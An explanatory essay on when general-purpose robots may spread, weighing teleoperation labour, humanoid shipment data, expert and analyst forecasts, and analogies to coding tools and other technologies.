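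People can supervise robots over the internet from far away. The Tokyo company Telexistence uses robots to restock shelves in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. In 2025 the news site Rest of World reported that about 60 people in Manila monitor them, each watching around 50 robots at a time. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot to pick it up. The workers earn $250 to $315 a month, about a week's pay at Tokyo's minimum wage.

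The supervisory jobs that robots create may therefore go to people in other countries, which would make it harder for a displaced shop worker to move into one. Some work has to stay local, such as cleaning up a spill or replacing a robot's broken arm. Remote supervision also makes robots cheaper to run while they are still unreliable. In the earlier example of a $30,000 robot, cutting the supervisor's pay from $30 an hour to $2 would reduce the running cost from $7.50 an hour to less than $3, before maintenance and installation.

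These jobs may not last long either, because more reliable robots need fewer people to help when they fail. The operators' corrections can also be used to train the robots, so better corrections may let the company manage with fewer operators sooner.

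## Forecasts of when general robots will spread

Published forecasts of when robots will change working life differ by decades. Some of that disagreement is real, but some arises because forecasters have different events in mind. At least four are worth separating:

1. A robot does a useful job that a customer pays for.
2. Robots can do most of the tasks in one setting, such as a home or a warehouse.
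3. Large numbers of robots save their users more than they cost.
4. Robots visibly raise a country's output.

Coding tools reached the first point in June 2022, when GitHub put Copilot on sale. They reached the second and third around the middle of 2026. By then agents could often finish a day's work, and businesses were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on them. It's less certain that most of those businesses profit from the agents, but they keep paying for them. Coding tools have not yet reached the fourth point. A forecast that robots will "arrive" in 2030 could be right about one of these points and wrong by ten years about another.

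### The first paid jobs

Levine told Patel in September 2025 that he hoped a useful robot would be at work within one or two years, which means by September 2027 at the latest. By useful he meant that it does something people want done, and well enough for real customers. In 2026 he told The Peterman Pod that robots might be starting in structured workplaces "now or next year".

He seems to be right about structured workplaces. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that AgiBot's G2 robots work on production lines at the electronics maker Longcheer and the car-parts maker Joyson. Galbot, another Chinese company, supplies robots for automated pharmacies, and in March it announced that the battery maker CATL had accepted its robots on a production line. But each of these jobs is narrow, so they don't establish that one robot can move between many jobs on instruction.

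AgiBot's executives went further and called 2026 the first year of large-scale deployment, according to China Daily. That description fits the number of robots better than the work they do. Over 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research, education and data collection, according to Counterpoint figures that 杨 also reports. Another 19 per cent were for guiding visitors and shoppers, 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots.

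Shipments then rose to more than 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) attributes most of the growth to shops, theme parks and public venues. The trade site HumanoidMegaHub gives AgiBot's share of shipments as 28.8 per cent, down from 43 per cent in the first half. If that is its share for the quarter, AgiBot shipped about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than its quarterly average earlier in the year. It would need to ship more than 25,000 in the fourth quarter to reach the low end of the 40,000 to 50,000 it expected for 2026.

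### Running a household

Levine's median estimate of five years, or 2030, is for a much harder job. He imagines telling a robot when to make dinner and which day to do the laundry, then leaving it to run the house for six months or a year. In the later interview, he said unstructured settings such as homes might be a few more years away, but probably not a decade.

He also explained why nobody can calculate that date from a trend. Developers of language models reached a stage where more data and larger models brought fairly predictable gains. He said robotics researchers are still working out which methods will improve in that way. His five-year estimate is therefore an expert's guess about unsolved research problems.

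Levine named two milestones that are easier to check. The first is a robot that enters a new setting and improves through its own experience until it is reliable enough to be useful, rather than stalling at about 50 per cent. The fleet that learned to pack phones with 98 per cent success came close, although people still marked every attempt. The second is a robot that uses common sense to recover from an unexpected mistake. Levine described a robot that couldn't open the cutlery drawer and began putting the utensils in the oven. It should recognise that they don't belong there and take them out. Figure's robot retried missed grasps without help, but an empty hand is much easier to detect than a silly decision.

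Figure achieved a 56 per cent success rate at three chores one year into Levine's five-year forecast. This is fast progress, but there is a long way to go, because a household has far more than three chores and the owner wants nearly all of them done without help.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, expects dexterity to take far longer. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that developers are training robots on the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, which people rely on constantly when they handle things. Video of people at work doesn't record touch, so a model trained on it lacks the information that matters most. Brooks expects plenty of "humanoids" in fifteen years, but thinks they will look like neither today's machines nor people. He has called the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking",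 according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

Brooks and Levine disagree less than they seem to. Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will learn to use their hands as people do, while Levine thinks a robot with two fingers and no legs might do most of the housework. Evidence since Brooks wrote weakens the strongest version of his argument. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of Holson's 15 everyday challenges within months, so robots can apparently do quite fiddly tasks without human-like touch. Brooks could still be right about speed and reliability, which the challenges did not measure. Both men have a commercial interest, as Levine co-founded Physical Intelligence and Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

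### Large-scale use

In January 2026 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2028 fewer than 100 companies would get humanoid robots beyond the experimental stage, and fewer than 20 would use them in production in factories and supply chains. According to Sellers, Gartner considered the technology too immature and expected purpose-built wheeled robots to do better in busy warehouses.

The number of companies may pass Gartner's limit of 20. Agility names GXO, Schaeffler, Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm as customers, and adding Longcheer, Joyson and CATL makes seven, with two years of the forecast left. UBTech, a Chinese maker, has raised its 2026 target for its industrial humanoids from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. But some of these sites may still be running trials, and a strict definition of a humanoid would exclude robots on wheels. Gartner's reasoning looks sounder than its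 number, because GXO has yet to see a return from its pilots.

IDC expects annual shipments to exceed 750,000 humanoids by 2030. If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, and shipments would have to grow by 93 per cent a year to reach IDC's figure. Whether that is a bold forecast depends on what one compares humanoids with. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and gives recent growth rates for several kinds of robot. Extending those rates from 16,000 gives very different results:

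| If humanoid output grew as fast as | Doubling time | Output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids until now | 6 months | 16 million |
| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 1 million |
| Robot arms | 8 years | 25,000 |

Output in 2026 has already passed the last figure. IDC expects humanoids to grow at close to the pace of four-legged robots, which seems reasonable, since Epoch AI warns that humanoids have grown so fast partly because they started from almost nothing. But customers could buy 750,000 humanoids for theme parks and classrooms without getting much work from them, so IDC could be right about shipments even if profitable use is still years away.

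JPMorgan separately forecasts American production of 300,000 to 400,000 humanoid robots in 2030 and 1.5 million in 2035 (Gunn, 2026, *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*). The 2030 range is at least 40 per cent of the 750,000 in the other forecast, whereas Chinese companies now make about 95 per cent of humanoids. For the two forecasts to agree, American output would have to more than triple every year. Tesla's planned factory could supply the 2030 American total by itself if it ran anywhere near capacity.

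### If demand were very strong

Some forecasters assume that robots are already good enough and estimate how fast factories could make them. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2025) concludes that output could reach a billion robots a year within about five years if manufacturers converted existing capacity, mainly in the car industry. He starts from about 10,000 robots a year at $100,000 each and assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production. A thousandfold increase in production would then bring the cost down to roughly $10,000 each.

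Todd justifies the figure of a billion robots by comparing their weight with that of the vehicles the world makes. About 90 million vehicles are made each year, and at 1.5 tonnes each they weigh as much as 2.2 billion robots of 60 kilograms, so by weight, half the car industry would be enough. But weight is a poor guide, because a billion robots with 40 actuators each would need 40 billion of these precise moving joints, far more than car factories make.

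Brooks doubts that costs can fall so far. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, he argues that computer chips became cheap because engineers could keep shrinking them, while a robot has to remain large enough to lift things. He thinks the price could fall fourfold at most. But robots can also become cheaper without shrinking, through simpler parts and longer production runs. The dispute over price matters less than it appears to, because over 12,000 working hours a $10,000 robot costs 83 cents an hour and a $25,000 robot about $2.10, before maintenance and supervision. Either would be cheap compared with a worker who costs $25 an hour, if it could do the job.

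Forethought's *The industrial explosion* considers what happens once AI does most of the thinking and robots build more robots. It forecasts that this physical expansion would start after the rapid progress in software and run more slowly. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. The paper tentatively suggests that self-replicating robots could double in about a year. Growing from a million robots to a billion requires about ten doublings, which would take about ten years at the faster rate and sixty at the slower one.

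None of these production estimates gives a date by itself. If Todd is right about the five years, that period starts when robots become capable enough, and Levine and Brooks disagree about when that will be.

### A visible effect on national output

American output is worth roughly $30 trillion a year, so half a per cent is $150 billion. If each robot does as much as a full-time worker who costs $50,000 a year, adding that much would take three million robots. With steady growth between JPMorgan's figures for 2030 and 2035, American manufacturers would have built that many by sometime in 2034.

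Even then the effect might be hard to see, because half a per cent spread over five years adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, less than growth normally varies from year to year. The calculation also assumes that every robot stays in the country and works, and that anyone it replaces finds an equally productive job. For a clear effect to appear before the mid-2030s, robots would therefore have to spread much faster than JPMorgan expects.

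Language models are a useful check on these forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, equal to a third of one per cent of American output, although some of that revenue comes from other countries. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) nevertheless finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

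### Matching robots to the history of coding tools

If robots follow the same path as coding tools, one could estimate when they will reach the position coding tools held in mid-2026 by adding the years coding tools took to get there to the date when robots reached a comparable starting point. That starting point is hard to choose.

| Starting point for robots | Matching event in coding | Years from that event to mid-2026 | Implied date for robots |
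|---|---|---|---|
| GXO hires Digit, June 2024 | Copilot goes on sale, June 2022 | 4 | Mid-2028 |
| Robots with learned models do paid factory work, late 2026 | Copilot goes on sale, June 2022 | 4 | Late 2030 |
| Physical Intelligence opens its models to other companies, October 2026 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to developers, June 2020 | 6 | Late 2032 |
| Robotics is still settling its methods, late 2026 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, February 2019 | 7.3 | Early 2034 |

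Changing only the starting point moves the forecast by nearly six years. The first row already looks wrong. AI wrote 29 per cent of American developers' new Python functions on GitHub two and a half years after Copilot went on sale, but robots do far less than that share of warehouse work the same length of time after GXO hired Digit. Although Digit's contract was for a real commercial job, the robot was much further from being generally useful than Copilot was.

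The second row matches Levine's forecast of 2030, but it equates a robot that does one factory job with a tool that could attempt almost any function. The third row compares similar events, because in both cases outside developers gained access to a model and began finding uses for it. The fourth row is closest to Levine's description. He contrasted robotics with the GPT-4 stage and described GPT-2 as something like "a parlor trick" that still showed researchers what to scale up. Robots already do more practical work than GPT-2 did, so the third row is probably the best match.

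### Adjusting for the differences

Even with a well-chosen starting point, a forecast based on software assumes that robots will improve and spread as fast as software. AI-assisted research could make them improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

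The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the remaining evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

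Some of this speed should reach robotics. Developers build robot models on language models, so robotics benefits when language models improve, and AI can write the training code and simulators. But AI can't speed up physical events, such as a towel falling, or shorten a week of reliability testing. Suppose a robotics programme needs five years, two for computer work and three for recording data, building machines and testing them. Doubling the speed of the computer work cuts the total to four years, which makes the programme 1.25 times as fast. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the programme would take about 4.4 years.

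How much robots would benefit from better software depends on whether hardware or software is holding them back. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra leans towards software, and thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Teleoperation offers a rough test. If a skilled person can do a job through a robot's cameras and arms, the hardware is good enough and the software is the limit. By that test, many chores need only better software, but delicate work, which operators do clumsily, also needs better hands.

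Money and experience could speed things up further. Investors are putting billions of dollars into humanoids, probably more than language models attracted at the GPT-2 stage, and many firms have already learned from coding agents how to delegate work to AI and check it. On the other side, customers must wait for robots to be safe around people, and for someone to manufacture and install them. A simple way to combine these is

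date of ability = start + R / a

date of profitable large-scale use = start + R / a + H

where R is the number of years coding tools took, a is how much faster robot research runs, and H is the extra time for hardware, safety and installation. Starting from December 2026:

| Case | R | a | Most tasks in one setting | H | Profitable large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 2 | Late 2028 | 1 | Late 2029 |
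| Middle | 6 | 1.25 | Autumn 2031 | 4 | Autumn 2035 |
| Slow | 7.3 | 1 | Spring 2034 | 8 | Spring 2042 |

The fast case assumes that all of METR's acceleration carries over and that factories already have robots to spare, as AgiBot and Agility do. In the middle case, H is the length of GXO's planned roll-out of Apollo. The slow case allows for customers who wait until their existing equipment wears out. These values are judgements, and readers can substitute their own. The middle case seems most plausible for warehouses and factories. Robots would probably reach homes later, because they need to handle more variety there with no trained staff nearby.

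### Are forecasts usually too slow?

Todd's scoring of AI forecasts suggests that those dates should be earlier. He compared predictions with what happened over about 18 months and found that the most cautious groups were the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts also underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September.

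However, the size of the error depended on what people were forecasting. Their forecasts of what AI could do were the least accurate. Most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. Most also expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet, and they were right. This record is a reason to expect robots to become capable sooner than forecast, but a weaker reason to expect large-scale use sooner, and no reason to expect an early effect on national output.

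At least one group of forecasters predicted AI ability fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7. The median was also fairly close on most other tests, but 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills. Robot makers have a worse forecasting record than AI companies. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and that he expected it to build several thousand. Tesla did not start making them on a production line until late 2026.

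In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast this happens. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test safety. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that use can lag decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. Mistakes are also dangerous in a good deal of physical work, so robots could face similar delays.

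Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. If they are right, METR's measure of faster progress may overstate how much AI helps with robotics research, where deciding what to build and which data to collect is open-ended.

Evidence from coding partly supports both positions. Programmers adopted agents within about a year, much faster than would be expected if organisations were slow to change, yet the typical team CircleCI measured was not finishing work faster. Neither position is a forecast about robots specifically, but Todd's evidence is stronger on when robots will be able to do a job, and Kapoor and colleagues' argument is stronger on when firms will profit from it.

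### The trouble with one precedent

All the dates in the timing comparison depend on one technology, coding tools, which people chose to compare with robots after seeing how fast the tools had spread. Electric motors took more than three decades to supply half of the power in American factories. Industrial robots are still concentrated in a few industries after 65 years. Driverless taxis took five years to get from their first public service to 14 million rides a year. If general robots started to spread in 2026, they would be widespread in the 2060s if they followed electric motors, would not spread generally within a working lifetime if they followed industrial robots, and would provide a modest service in a few cities by 2031 if they followed driverless taxis.

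The forecast therefore shifts by decades depending on the precedent, and by six years depending on the starting point chosen within the coding precedent. We also can't tell from one case how much such intervals normally vary. The four years between Copilot's launch and the agents of 2026 might be typical of tools based on large AI models, or they might reflect how easily programmers can test code and undo mistakes.
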